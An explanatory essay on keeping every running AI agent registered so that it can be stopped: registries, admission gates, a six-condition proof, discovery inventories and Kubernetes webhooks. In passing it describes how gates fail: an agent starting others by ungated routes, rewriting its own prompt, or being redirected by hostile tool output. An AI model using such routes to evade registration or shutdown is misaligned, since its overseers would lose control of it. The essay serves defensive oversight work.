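# Register-before-run: refusing to start AI agents that are not on record

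## What it means to register an agent before it runs

Under register-before-run, a platform refuses to start any AI agent that has no entry in the organization's register, which is its list of permitted agents. Each entry, called a record, names at least the program to run, its owner, its purpose and how to stop it. Any component that can refuse to start an unrecorded agent is called a gate. The rule exists because an organization that wants to stop all its agents has to know which ones are running. A gate should ensure that the register includes every running agent, but whether it does depends on, among other things, what was already running when the gate was installed and which machines it covers.

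Governments have begun to recommend something close to register-before-run. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises developers to keep a trusted registry of agents and to deny access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from it. Six cyber-security agencies from five countries wrote the guidance together, and CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies among them, announced it on 1 May. Under this guidance, an unregistered agent could still start, but it would fail when it tried to reach other systems.

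### The parts of a running agent

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes a task in ordinary language and carries out a series of actions, with a language model deciding their kind, order and number along the way. In an agent that chases unpaid invoices, for example, the model picks each action. A program known as the harness calls the model in a loop, carries out the action and feeds back the result. Written instructions set the task and its limits, and tools let the harness look up accounts and send mail. Credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that prove to another system which account a program acts for) give the harness access to the accounting system and the mail server. The harness also needs a machine to run on.

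These parts can run in different places. The model may run in its vendor's data centre, the harness in the company's cloud account and the accounting system with a third firm. The company's own platform might start only the harness, which it runs as a workload, meaning a container, function or job that a platform starts and stops as a unit.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how engineers separated three parts of the company's hosted agent service that had shared one container: the harness, the session log and the sandbox in which the model's code runs. If a sandbox now fails, the harness reports the failure to the model as a tool error, and the model can request a new sandbox. If the harness fails, a new one reads the session log and resumes from the last event.

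Anthropic built this design for reliability, and it works well for that, but a deliberate kill can look much like a crash. Stopping only the sandbox removes one of the agent's tools, perhaps for a few seconds. Counting sandboxes also doesn't give the number of agents, since some sessions never need one and a single agent can use several. The record therefore has to identify what must be stopped to end the agent, which in this design is the harness and whatever would restart it.

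### Why shutdown needs a complete list

Suppose a retailer has forty agents on record and learns that a tool they all use has started returning hostile instructions. The operator stops all forty. An agent that a sales analyst built but never recorded uses the same tool, and it keeps emailing customers through the night. Nobody looks for it because the dashboard shows all forty agents as stopped.

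A better stop button would not have helped, because the forty-first agent has no record to disable. To use the kill switch that Okta, an identity-management company, offers for AI agents, an administrator manually disables the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server. The agent can then obtain no new tokens. Each step requires something the administrator can find in the system.

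Registered agents can also drop off the list. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) describes teams that delete an agent from the dashboard while its credentials stay valid, its scheduled jobs stay in the queue and another agent still holds half of a task the deleted agent passed on. The article warns that an agent may vanish from the inventory months before its credentials leave the permissions list. The order of retirement therefore matters for shutdown, because deleting the record before stopping the work leaves an unlisted agent still active. Agents that start other agents add to the problem because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note, operators cannot always see the sub-agents.

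Gaps in a register matter more for shutdown than for most other purposes. A finance team that knows of 99 percent of its agents can estimate its costs well enough, but a shutdown that relies on the register will miss any agent not on it. If a company has 200 agents and each independently has a 99 percent chance of being on the register, the chance that all of them are on it is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. Real omissions cluster in particular teams and platforms, so the figure is only an illustration, but a complete register still becomes less likely as the number of agents grows. IBM's *What is AI Agent Sprawl?* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will use over 150,000 agents by 2028. A register that covered 99.99 percent of those would still omit about fifteen.

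Few organizations seem close to that. Only 18 percent keep a current and complete inventory of their agents, according to research that IBM quotes from its own business institute. Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure* reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82 percent of organizations had unknown agents running, while 68 percent of respondents expressed high confidence in their visibility. Token Security commissioned the survey, and its chief executive argues in the same article that agents need a new kind of security, so the exact number warrants some caution. The mismatch between the two figures is more informative than either alone. Respondents can report only the unknown agents that someone has since found, so surveys miss any that remain undiscovered.

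### What a record contains

Kaptein and colleagues give one of the clearer published formats for a registration record. It holds the agent's registered purpose, risk classification, owner, tool configuration and a cryptographic hash of its definition at the time of registration. A hash is a short number computed from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

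Two checks enforce registration, using only the agent and its record. When someone deploys an agent, a component that the paper calls the Policy Engine rejects it if its purpose, risk class or owner is missing. When a task starts, the engine recomputes the hash of the definition about to run and compares it with the stored one. The check returns 0 if they match and 1, meaning a definite violation, if they differ. A revised prompt or an added tool therefore requires a new registration, which produces a new hash and retires the old version.

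Comparing hashes ties a record to a particular agent, so that nobody can register a harmless version and quietly run another under its name. But a matching hash shows only that the definition is the same, and the paper stresses that the same agent can still behave differently from one run to the next. An agent that rewrites its own prompt during a task would also go unnoticed until the next task starts if hashes are compared only at the start. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so how often honest updates would fail the check is an open question.

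The format does not record where the agent runs or how to stop it, and shutdown requires both. *MAGIQ* (2026), a research design for governing agents with cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers, adds the agent's location. Users register each agent with a device name, a network address and a port, and sign this information together with the agent's keys. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute from a document. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to confirm who signed the document and that it has not changed since. The provider checks the signatures, confirms that the agent's name and address are unique, stores an entry that links the agent to its user, and signs the agent's information as well. The signatures thus add a record of who vouched for the agent and where it should run to what the first format's hash provides, which is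 a way to identify the agent itself.

Commercial records can contain much less information. In HashiCorp's *Agent registry*, part of its Vault software for managing secrets and access, a record must have a display name and point to an existing identity, but the owner and the description of the agent's purpose are optional. An operator could therefore have a valid record for every agent and still not know whom to contact in an emergency.

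### Listing, identifying, authorizing and admitting

People use "registering an agent" for four acts. Listing is writing a record of the agent. Identification is issuing a credential that the agent presents to other systems. Authorization is deciding which actions the agent may take, and admission is deciding whether it may run at all. An organization can do any of these without the others.

HashiCorp explicitly separates giving an agent an identity from registering it. Every agent record in Vault needs an identity, but an identity does not need a record. If an identity has no record, Vault treats the client as a non-agent and applies none of its agent-specific rules. An unregistered agent can therefore hold working credentials and look like an ordinary program, so a list of identities is a poor substitute for a list of agents. *MAGIQ* uses one procedure to create both the keys and the registry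 entry, which may be why the two terms are easily confused.

Identifiers for agents were also first meant to show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and which one. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed them for this purpose, alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. They help a bank or website dealing with an agent, but they don't give the owner a list of agents that are running and haven't contacted anyone yet.

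Authorization limits what agents may do but doesn't count them. Vault sets a ceiling on what a registered agent may do on someone else's behalf. A request succeeds only if both that person's own permissions and the agent's ceiling allow it, so an agent with no ceiling policies can do nothing on anyone's behalf. This helps protect against an agent that borrows a powerful user's rights. But the ceiling does not apply to requests the agent makes as itself, and it does not affect whether the agent starts.

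Register-before-run adds an admission step, which is separate from authentication and authorization. Kubernetes, widely used software for running containers across many machines, has all three. A request to create a workload first passes authentication, which establishes who is asking, and then authorization, which establishes whether that person or program may make such a request. Admission controllers then examine the contents of the workload, and if any of them rejects it, the request ends before Kubernetes stores the workload. Switch's *Access Control* phrases the three stages as questions: "Who are you?", "Are you allowed to do this?" and "Does this follow the rules?"

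The first two questions are about the requester, usually an engineer or a deployment program, and the third is about the workload. If the organization has written a rule requiring a record, an engineer with full permission to create containers can therefore still be refused because this container has none.

### Where a gate can stand

An organization can apply a registration rule at several points in an agent's lifecycle, and each choice fails to cover a different kind of agent.

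| Point | What the gate can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Whether the software comes from an approved process and has a record | Software that someone built elsewhere |
| Creation | Whether the request for a new workload cites a record | Workloads that already exist, and other platforms |
| Start | Whether the record is still valid and the hash matches | Changes after the start |
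| Model call | Whether the caller's credential belongs to a recorded agent | Agents that use another model account or a local model |
| Tool call | Whether this agent may use this tool now | Agents that need no gated tool, or reach the same system another way |

The early gates come closest to the literal meaning of register-before-run. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes such a design for AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. According to the paper, the usual practice is to evaluate an agent, decide on it and then register it. In this design, registration comes first. An agent enters the registry as a draft, with its model, tools, owner and deployment path on record, and evaluators then test it. A small program reads the scores from the record and checks them against set thresholds before it submits the agent for approval and publication. Drafts therefore run during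 testing, after registration but before approval, so an operator who wants to stop every agent has to stop the drafts too.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if a system evaluates permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. Similarly, an agent that started on Monday can keep running after someone withdraws its record on Tuesday. Gates at the model and tool calls can catch that agent because it must pass through them each time it makes a call. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) sets out a sequence in which the system checks each tool call's format, then policy, then risks such as sensitive data leaving the organization, then cost and rate limits, before executing the call in a sandbox with minimal privileges.

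Later gates work only if the agent cannot bypass them. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, in which the agent itself calls the checking component and may skip the call, from enforced compliance, in which every action must pass through that component. Anthropic partly enforces compliance by keeping the credentials for custom tools in a vault outside the sandbox. A proxy fetches them and makes the call, so code that the model writes never has the credentials to call the service directly. But an agent that can run code may still start other processes or alter its own environment. Kaptein and colleagues concede that enforcement depends on the assumption that the agent stays inside the governed environment, and they list complete enforcement against agents that modify themselves as an open problem.

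## The argument that a gate makes the register complete

A company that installs a gate wants to be able to say that, from then on, every running agent has a record. If A(t) is the set of agents running at time t and R(t) is the set of agents that have a record at that time, the claim is that A(t) ⊆ R(t) for every t after the gate is installed, meaning that every member of A(t) is also in R(t).

A(t) must be contained in R(t), but the reverse need not hold. R(t) may include idle agents, such as one that works only at the end of the month, and trying to stop one takes an operator a few seconds. An agent in A(t) that is missing from R(t) is dangerous because a shutdown would miss it.

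### Proof by induction

These sets change only when an agent starts, an agent ends, someone adds a record, or someone removes one. If the containment holds when the gate is installed, and none of these events can break it, then it holds from then on. Showing this requires six conditions.

- Baseline: nothing unrecorded was running when the gate went in.
- Coverage: every way of starting an agent passes the gate.
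- Refusal: the gate always refuses a start that has no record, and those it governs cannot remove it.
- Binding: the record describes what actually runs.
- Unit: one start means one agent.
- Timing: the record exists before the start and lasts until the agent ends.

Baseline gives A(0) ⊆ R(0). Now suppose the containment holds just before some event. If an agent ends, A loses a member and the containment still holds. If someone adds a record, R grows and the containment still holds. If someone removes a record, timing guarantees that its agent has already ended.

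The remaining event is a start. Coverage ensures that the start reaches the gate, and refusal ensures that it goes ahead only if it has a record. Binding ensures that the record is for the agent about to run, and unit ensures that the start adds only that agent to A. The new member of A is therefore already in R. No event breaks the containment, so it holds after any number of events.

The proof is short enough to look circular. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) addresses the same objection to its own gate, which an agent's actions must pass before they affect the outside world. The objection is that the paper's theorem shows only that a gate enforcing four properties enforces those four properties. The paper responds that checking the premises against the actual software exposed two bugs, one of them a clash between runs that reused the same key. The induction here is useful in a similar way. It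 gives a company six conditions to check in its own systems, though it shows nothing about those systems until someone checks them.

None of the conditions requires the model to behave well. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a comparable result for a monitor that intercepts agents' actions, and its proof also holds for any agent, provided the monitor intercepts every action and interprets it correctly. A hostile agent would still make coverage and refusal harder to maintain than a docile one would, since it might look for another way to start agents.

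### Origins in computer security

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, although some of them might write hostile programs for it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. That list already included permission to execute a program, so a gate on starting agents applies a small part of the design. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* credits the concept to work by Lampson, Graham, Denning and others. It describes the mechanism as a way to contain running programs, and says a full model of security would have to build on it.

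Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The coverage condition applies "always invoked" to starting agents, and the refusal condition includes "tamper-proof". None of the six conditions corresponds to the size requirement, because it concerns whether anyone can find out that the conditions hold. A gate built from hundreds of overlapping rules might satisfy all six without anyone being able to show it.

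One computer of the time, the HIS 635, failed these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system, which read and wrote data on the program's behalf, mostly ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not qualify as the monitor itself, because it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. Anderson's rule is that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements. By that rule, a deployment tool that a company exempts from its gate needs as much scrutiny as the gate, since the tool can start anything.

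Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the principle of complete mediation its usual wording: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied it to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. At those times, a gate might be down while workloads come back up. They were also skeptical of systems that store the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

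The principle of fail-safe defaults explains why the register lists permitted agents rather than forbidden ones. If a legitimate agent is mistakenly left off a list of permitted agents, the gate refuses it and its owner complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden agents tends to let a forbidden agent through, and probably nobody notices.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce. The monitor checks a single execution step by step and halts it before a step that would break the rule. It has no access to future steps or other possible runs, so it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where every violation happens at a definite point and nothing later can undo it.

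The containment claim, that every running agent has a record, is a safety property. If an unrecorded agent runs, the violation occurs as soon as it starts, and adding a record later does not undo it. A rule that every agent must eventually get a record is not a safety property, because a missing record could always still arrive and a monitor could never detect a violation and intervene. A gate can therefore enforce registration before an agent starts, but not at some unspecified later time.

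A rule that lets agents register up to an hour after they start would be hard to enforce. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. They show that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that every request must receive a response within a fixed time, because it cannot prevent the tick that breaks the rule. A one-hour limit on registration has the same form. An operator could kill unregistered agents after 59 minutes, but would first have to find them.

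### Objections to the six conditions

A company can establish the baseline by stopping everything on a machine and letting workloads return only through the gate. Searching alone cannot establish it, because a search may miss unrecorded agents, and that doubt was a reason to install the gate. From the restart onward, the claim holds for that machine, provided the gate starts before the workloads do. A hospital may be unable to stop everything at once, but it could restart its machines in turn and exclude those it has not yet restarted from the claim.

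Coverage is probably the hardest condition to verify because it concerns every possible route to starting an agent. Saltzer and Schroeder note that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, and that proving it means showing that every threat has been anticipated. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages. Whoever writes the rule has to identify every way to send one, and there may be many, some of them deep inside the system. An agent might likewise start from a scheduler, a developer's test tool, or a file read by an admitted interpreter (a program that runs other programs).

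It may be safer to remove routes than to list them. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor at the edge of the isolated environment in which an agent runs. The environment has no other channel, so the monitor covers everything that passes in or out, whereas a monitor placed at the tool calls covers only the actions that the agent declares. *Stop Means Stop* uses a guard in the operating system's kernel to block a tool process from reaching any network destination except the gate. Both designs check what agents do after they start, but the method also applies to starting agents, since an agent that cannot reach any other computing service cannot start a second agent there.

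Somebody has to administer the gate, and that person can switch it off. The condition allows for this by applying only to those the gate governs, but it fails if the administrators also run agents under the gate or if an agent obtains their credentials. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mechanisms that need two keys, which different people can hold. A written instruction for agents to register any agent they start is much weaker than a gate. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that a model receives the rules in its prompt together with the untrusted text they are meant to govern, so that text can override the rules.

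A record can still match an agent's harness and instructions exactly after a vendor changes the model it hosts for that agent. Whether binding still holds depends on which parts the record defines as the agent. A company can include the model version in the record, but it then relies on the vendor to report changes.

The unit condition assumes that people can agree on how to count agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. To assign legal liability, they want to tie each action to a responsible human and also to tell the AIs apart as actors with their own goals. An operator planning a shutdown often needs to know only which agents stop together.

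An agent that passes the gate can still end up running without a record. Someone could delete the record in the milliseconds between the gate's check and the agent's start, or the record could expire while the agent is running, with no request for the gate to refuse. A platform can prevent both by having the gate control the removal of records, refuse it while the agent is starting or running, and allow no automatic expiry during that time. An operator then has to stop the agent before removing its record. This condition also delays the agent's start, which matters most for agents that spawn others in quick succession.

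### Three thought experiments

Suppose a gate admits one process, with one record, and the process then runs 200 agents inside it. The gate has worked as its rule requires, but the register lists only one of the agents running. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) also counts a system of several agents acting together as an agent, so under its definition there could be 201.

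The company can still make the weaker claim that every running agent is inside a recorded workload. That is enough for an emergency stop if all 200 agents end with the process. It does not help an operator who needs to stop the one agent that is leaking customer data while the other 199 keep working. It is also not enough if an agent can hand a task to something outside the process, because that task continues after the stop.

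In the second case, an agent starts in the morning with a record that describes it as chasing unpaid invoices. At noon someone edits a file that the agent reads on each pass through its loop, and from then on it issues refunds. A gate that acts only when an agent starts would not check this change. If the record identifies the process, the agent is still on record and an operator can still stop it. If the record identifies the agent's definition, an unrecorded agent has been running since noon. Either way, an order to stop every agent that issues refunds would miss it, because its record mentions only invoices.

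The proof still holds when an agent's definition changes if the company treats the change as the end of one agent and the start of another, so that it has to pass the gate. Someone then has to decide which changes count. An agent's memory and the emails it reads also affect what it does, and requiring a new record for every email would halt the work.

The third case has no agent program. An employee asks a model in a chat window how to clear a backlog of supplier payments, then carries out each step by hand. The model chooses the actions and their order, much as it does in an ordinary agent, but the employee takes the place of the harness. Blycha and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that selects and takes actions without a human approving each one. The arrangement doesn't meet that definition if the employee considers every payment, but it arguably does if they copy the steps without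 reading them.

A gate on workloads does not help in either version. In Basin and colleagues' terms, the company can at most observe the employee's typing, perhaps through the accounting system's log, and the gate cannot prevent it. The company has to leave this case out of its claim and rely on other controls, such as a limit on what the employee may pay.

### The declared boundary

The claim therefore needs a stated boundary, which might specify the cloud accounts and machines included, what counts as an agent, and the date from which the baseline holds. If the six conditions hold, every agent running within that boundary has a record, though the register may be missing any number of agents outside it.

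Several recent papers on controlling agents state a similar limit. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) treats mediation as complete only if the agent has no other way to act. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) explicitly assumes that a deployment has no alternative execution paths, so whoever installs the system has to make sure of this.

A company should draw the boundary around everything it needs to be able to stop, and only then check whether the gate covers all of it. If it defines the boundary as whatever the gate covers, the register is complete by definition, even when the gate is on a single laptop. At many companies, the gate may well not cover all the agents it should. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organizations already have agents in use that nobody approved, but they cite no survey for this.

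Even inside the boundary, a complete register means only that each agent has a record. An agent with a perfect record can still pay the wrong supplier, and the record doesn't prove that anyone can stop it. Schneider assumes his monitor has enough control over a program to halt it at any step, but a gate on starts has that control only before the agent runs. After that, stopping the agent depends on whether the method in its record works. A company could have a complete register of 500 agents and a stop procedure that nobody has tried since the company last changed platforms.

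## Preventing unrecorded agents compared with finding them

Instead of refusing to start unrecorded agents, a company can let every agent start and then look for those without a record. This produces a discovery inventory, a list the company builds from evidence of running workloads. Accountants have long faced the same choice with payments, and their terms for it also apply to agents.

### Preventive and detective controls

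The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US audit regulator's standard for auditing companies' financial controls, calls a control preventive if it is meant to stop errors or fraud from occurring, and detective if it is meant to find those that have already occurred. By these definitions, a gate that refuses to start unrecorded agents is preventive, and a discovery inventory that finds existing ones is detective.

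Suppose a furniture shop receives an invoice for 50 chairs. Before paying, a clerk compares it with the delivery receipt, which shows 40, and holds the payment. This is a preventive control. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) uses this kind of matching as an example of a control on a single activity. At the end of the month, a colleague compares the shop's books with its bank statement and finds a payment the clerk never saw. This comparison, which accountants call reconciliation, is a detective control.

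The clerk could match every invoice perfectly and never learn of that payment, which is one reason auditors want both kinds of control. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 also requires both. According to the Center for Audit Quality, public companies must control who may carry out transactions and must compare, "at reasonable intervals", their recorded assets with the assets that exist. A company that applied this rule to agents would regularly compare its register with what is running, even if it trusted its gate to stop unregistered agents.

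GAO, the US government's audit office, emphasizes preventive controls in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which it says generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources. If managers cannot put a better preventive control in place, GAO says they should strengthen and speed up detection. GAO expects such situations to be rare, but they may be common with agents, because employees can run them on computers that the company does not manage.

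SUNY New Paltz's *Preventative and Detective Controls* adds that prevention takes a major effort at the start and little afterwards, while detection is a continuous expense. That may understate the work of maintaining a check that blocks unregistered agents, since each new platform gives developers another way to start them. COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations whose framework guides companies' internal controls, describes a fictional university that relied too heavily on detection. Its staff spent so long correcting earlier errors that processing slowed, and the university moved more checks to the start. The example explains the reasoning but is not evidence for it.

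Security standards cover both finding unrecorded components and recording components as they are installed. myctrl.tools' *CM-8(3) Automated Unauthorized Component Detection* reproduces a control from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the US standards institute NIST. The control requires organizations to search for unauthorized hardware, software and firmware, then cut off its network access, isolate it or notify someone. Another control in the catalogue, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, requires them to update the inventory as part of every installation and removal. It does not require the platform to refuse an unlisted installation, so it is weaker than a register-before-run rule.

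### How discovery finds agents

Agents leave evidence in several places. Help Net Security's *Astrix advances AI agent security platform to govern shadow and enterprise agents* describes four ways a product from the security vendor Astrix collects it. The article relays the vendor's claims and gives no detection rates.

The product connects to AI platforms such as Microsoft Copilot, Amazon Bedrock and Salesforce Agentforce and retrieves the agents registered there. This should work well for agents, including idle ones, that employees build with a platform's own tools. It will not find an agent that runs as a script on a rented server, or one in a platform account that the company never connected.

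An unrecorded agent usually still has to log in to the systems it uses. Astrix therefore monitors credentials meant for programs, such as API keys and service accounts, and infers from their use that an agent exists. But the use of a key alone does not distinguish an agent from a nightly backup program, and several agents may share one key. An agent that works through an employee's login can look like the employee.

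Sensors offer another source of evidence. Security software on laptops and servers can detect which programs are running, and network sensors can detect which outside services a machine contacts. Astrix uses data from both, and from browser extensions, to find agents that run locally, such as those inside the code editor Cursor. A contractor's laptop with no sensor is invisible unless its traffic crosses the company's network. Even then, encryption usually hides the content, so a connection to a model vendor could come from an agent or from a person using a chatbot.

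A company can add custom connectors that feed data from in-house and unusual services to the discovery product. With these connectors, Astrix claims, "No agent or service falls outside the inventory." This marketing claim seems unlikely to hold in general, because somebody must know that a service exists before connecting it.

An operator who uses all four methods must also recognize when they have found the same agent more than once. One agent might appear as a platform entry, a key and a running process, and an operator who counts these as three agents will search for two that don't exist. But merging entries too readily hides real agents. Duplicates also occur in ordinary inventories. Open Security Architecture notes that scanning a network over both IPv4 and IPv6 can list one component twice.

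A search can also miss workloads that are not running at the time. *CM-8 System Component Inventory*, another copy of NIST's control, notes that virtual machines are not visible to the network when they are not in use, and accepts an inventory that is as complete as is reasonable. Such an inventory may be good enough for planning software upgrades, but in an emergency shutdown, an agent on a dormant machine could start again after the operator believes everything has stopped.

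### Errors, delays and costs

When a gate refuses a legitimate agent, its developer notices and complains. When a discovery tool lists an ordinary program as an agent, an analyst loses some time. Both can also miss agents without anyone noticing. A gate misses agents that start by a route it does not cover, while discovery misses agents that leave no recognizable evidence in the places it searches. Each may therefore catch agents that the other misses.

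Relying on discovery also leaves an unrecorded agent time to act. Suppose one starts at nine on Monday morning, a scan finds it that night, and an analyst stops it at noon on Tuesday. If it sends one email a minute, it will have sent 1,620. According to GAO, the effectiveness of a detective control depends on how promptly someone corrects the problem, so a faster scan helps little if nobody reads the results. NIST warns that attackers can use unmanaged software as a base for attacking other parts of a network, so even an agent that does nothing harmful itself poses a risk until someone stops it.

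A gate makes more work for developers, who have to complete a record before they can run anything. How much more depends heavily on what else the company requires at registration. Astrix, which sells an alternative to waiting for governance reviews, says these reviews take weeks while developers deploy agents in minutes. A delay of weeks would plausibly push developers towards machines with no gate. A company can avoid much of the delay by letting an agent start in a restricted test environment once it has a record, and leaving the longer review until the agent needs access to real data.

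Discovery leaves the security team to trace the owner of each agent it finds. Emett, Eulerich and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, recommend that every generative AI tool have a named owner with the authority to change it. A gate can require the developer to name that owner before the agent starts. A discovery tool may have to infer the owner from whoever created a key, and that person may have left the company.

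Someone also has to deal with refusals. In one of COSO's examples, a purchasing system blocks orders from unapproved suppliers and lists them in a report, which a manager reviews daily to correct or cancel each order. A similar report for the gate would help a developer who made a small mistake in a record and show the operator which teams keep trying to run unrecorded agents.

If a gate breaks, it may block new work across the company or let everything through, depending on its settings. A broken discovery tool lets work continue, but its list goes out of date, and the operator could rely on that list months later in an emergency.

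### Google's move from monitoring to enforcement

Google has used both prevention and detection at one checkpoint. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) describes Binary Authorization, which checks before deployment that software has passed the required steps. Google launches more than four billion containers a week on its internal system, so it could hardly review them by hand.

Google first ran the checks in a monitoring mode, which recorded violations without blocking anything. This exposed problems such as outdated software without disrupting production, but the operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now usually turns on enforcement for new projects after a brief period of monitoring to check that the rules are correct. It also writes policies for whole parts of the organization, so they apply to new projects automatically.

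Nevertheless, Lees and Chuvakin advise newcomers to begin with monitoring and use the logs to make existing systems comply before enforcing any rules. This fits Google's own practice, because a new project has no old workloads for a strict rule to block. A company that already runs hundreds of agents could interrupt important work if it began enforcing such a rule without warning.

This is a vendor's account of a product it also sells, and it gives no figures for the time saved. It also concerns where software came from rather than whether an agent has a record. Most importantly, Google's monitoring covered only software that reached the checkpoint, not workloads that had started some other way. The account therefore gives some reason to block violations at a checkpoint instead of only logging them, but it is little help in estimating how many agents a gate or a discovery inventory would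 miss.

### An example with 1,000 agents

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 1,000 agents running. Its gate covers 95 percent of them, and its discovery tool finds 80 percent. The gate then misses 50 agents and the tool misses 200. Both controls could miss the same 50 agents or have no misses in common, so the number of agents missed by both could be anywhere from 0 to 50.

| Arrangement | Agents still unknown |
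|---|---|
| Discovery alone | 200 |
| Gate alone | 50 |
| Both, if discovery finds 80 percent of the agents outside the gate | 10 |
| Both, if discovery finds 30 percent of the agents outside the gate | 35 |

If there are N agents, the gate covers a share g of them, and discovery finds a share d of the rest, then N × (1 − g) × (1 − d) agents remain unknown. With 1,000 agents and a gate that covers 95 percent of them, 10 remain unknown if discovery finds 80 percent of the rest (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2), and 35 if it finds 30 percent (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.7).

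The lower rate is probably more realistic. An agent on a personal laptop avoids both the gate and the sensors because the company does not manage the machine. Someone who deliberately avoids registration may also avoid company credentials. The discovery tool's overall rate could still be 80 percent if it found 785 of the 950 agents behind the gate and only 15 of the 50 outside it.

The tool found about 83 percent of the registered agents, which the operator can check against the register, but only 15 of the 50 unregistered ones. The operator could easily assume that it found 83 percent of those too, and so estimate that there are about 18 in total and three left to find, rather than 35. Testing a discovery tool on registered agents therefore gives too favourable a result if unregistered agents are harder to find.

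If d stays at 30 percent, the company would need to raise the gate's coverage from 95 to about 98.6 percent to cut the number of unknown agents to 10. Alternatively, it could look for evidence it can get without managing the machine, such as payments to model vendors in employees' expense claims.

### What discovery adds to a gate

An advantage of discovery is that it doesn't need cooperation from the people who build agents. Emett and colleagues use "shadow AI" for systems that operate outside formal IT oversight, and note that generative AI is so easy to adopt that such systems can appear without going through official channels. A discovery tool can find some of these agents even if their developers have never heard of the register, provided the company has access to the relevant logs, accounts or machines.

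Searching for unrecorded agents also helps a company prepare to install a gate. According to Becker, a training company, COSO's roadmap for generative AI has organizations list their tools, including shadow AI, before they design controls. A search cannot guarantee the baseline condition, but it lets the company register the agents it finds before it stops everything and restarts through the gate. Fewer legitimate agents then fail to restart, and managers may be more willing to approve the shutdown.

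Once the gate is installed, discovery can reveal where it fails. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Are there Different Types of Internal Controls?*, detective controls provide evidence that preventive ones work. But a search gives much stronger evidence that the gate has failed than that it works. If the search finds an unrecorded agent that started inside the boundary after the baseline date, at least one of the six conditions has failed. If it finds nothing, the gate may be working, or the search may be missing the same agents the gate misses. The PCAOB accordingly tells auditors that the absence of errors does not show that a control works, and that they must test the control itself.

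Operators can test a gate directly by trying to start a harmless, unrecorded workload through each known route and checking that the gate refuses it. This is better evidence about those routes than any number of scans that find no unrecorded agents. The test doesn't cover routes that nobody has thought of, but discovery can find agents that started through them.

The operator then has to correct both the agent and the route by which it started. Suppose 12 of the 15 agents found outside the gate in the example came from one forgotten scheduler. Registering those 12 would not stop the scheduler from starting more. If the company puts the scheduler behind the gate and restarts its jobs, any agents there that the search missed must also be registered before they can run again.

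## Kubernetes admission control as a gate on new workloads

Kubernetes runs containers on a cluster of machines called nodes. It starts them in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that run together on the same node. To create a pod, a person or program sends a request to the API server, which saves approved requests in a database called etcd. A scheduler then picks a node for the pod, and the kubelet, a program on that node, starts the containers. On Kubernetes, an agent's harness would typically run in a pod.

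Nearly every new pod begins as a request to the API server, so a company can put a gate there that refuses pods with no record.

### From request to running pod

Suppose a deployment program asks the API server to create a pod that will run an invoice agent. The server returns error 401 if the program fails authentication. It returns error 403 if the program's account is not allowed to create pods in the requested namespace (a named part of the cluster that often belongs to one team).

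Admission comes next, starting with mutating controllers, which may change the request. One might add a memory limit, and another might add a second container that collects logs. The server then validates the changed pod against the schema, which defines the fields a pod can have. Validating controllers then examine the result and can refuse it but not change it. If every controller approves the pod, the server writes it to etcd.

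A registration check should be one of the validating controllers. If it ran earlier, another controller could add a container with a different agent after the check had approved the pod. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* recommends validating checks for any policy that depends on an object's final state.

A pod that the gate approves may never be created, because another check can still refuse it or the server can lose power before saving it. If the gate marks a record as "running" when it approves a pod, the record will sometimes be wrong, so another program has to compare the records with the pods that exist.

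A rule about creating pods also has no effect when someone runs a command inside a running container, because this creates no pod. According to the Kubernetes documentation, admission controllers can block requests to connect to a pod, but the company has to write a separate rule for those requests.

### Webhooks and built-in policies

A company can add its own check as a webhook, which is a separate server that the API server calls. The API server sends it the operation, the account that made the request and the full contents of the new object. The webhook replies with the request's identifier and a field that allows or refuses the request, and it can add a message for the developer. Because the company writes the webhook's code, it can have the webhook look up a record in an external database.

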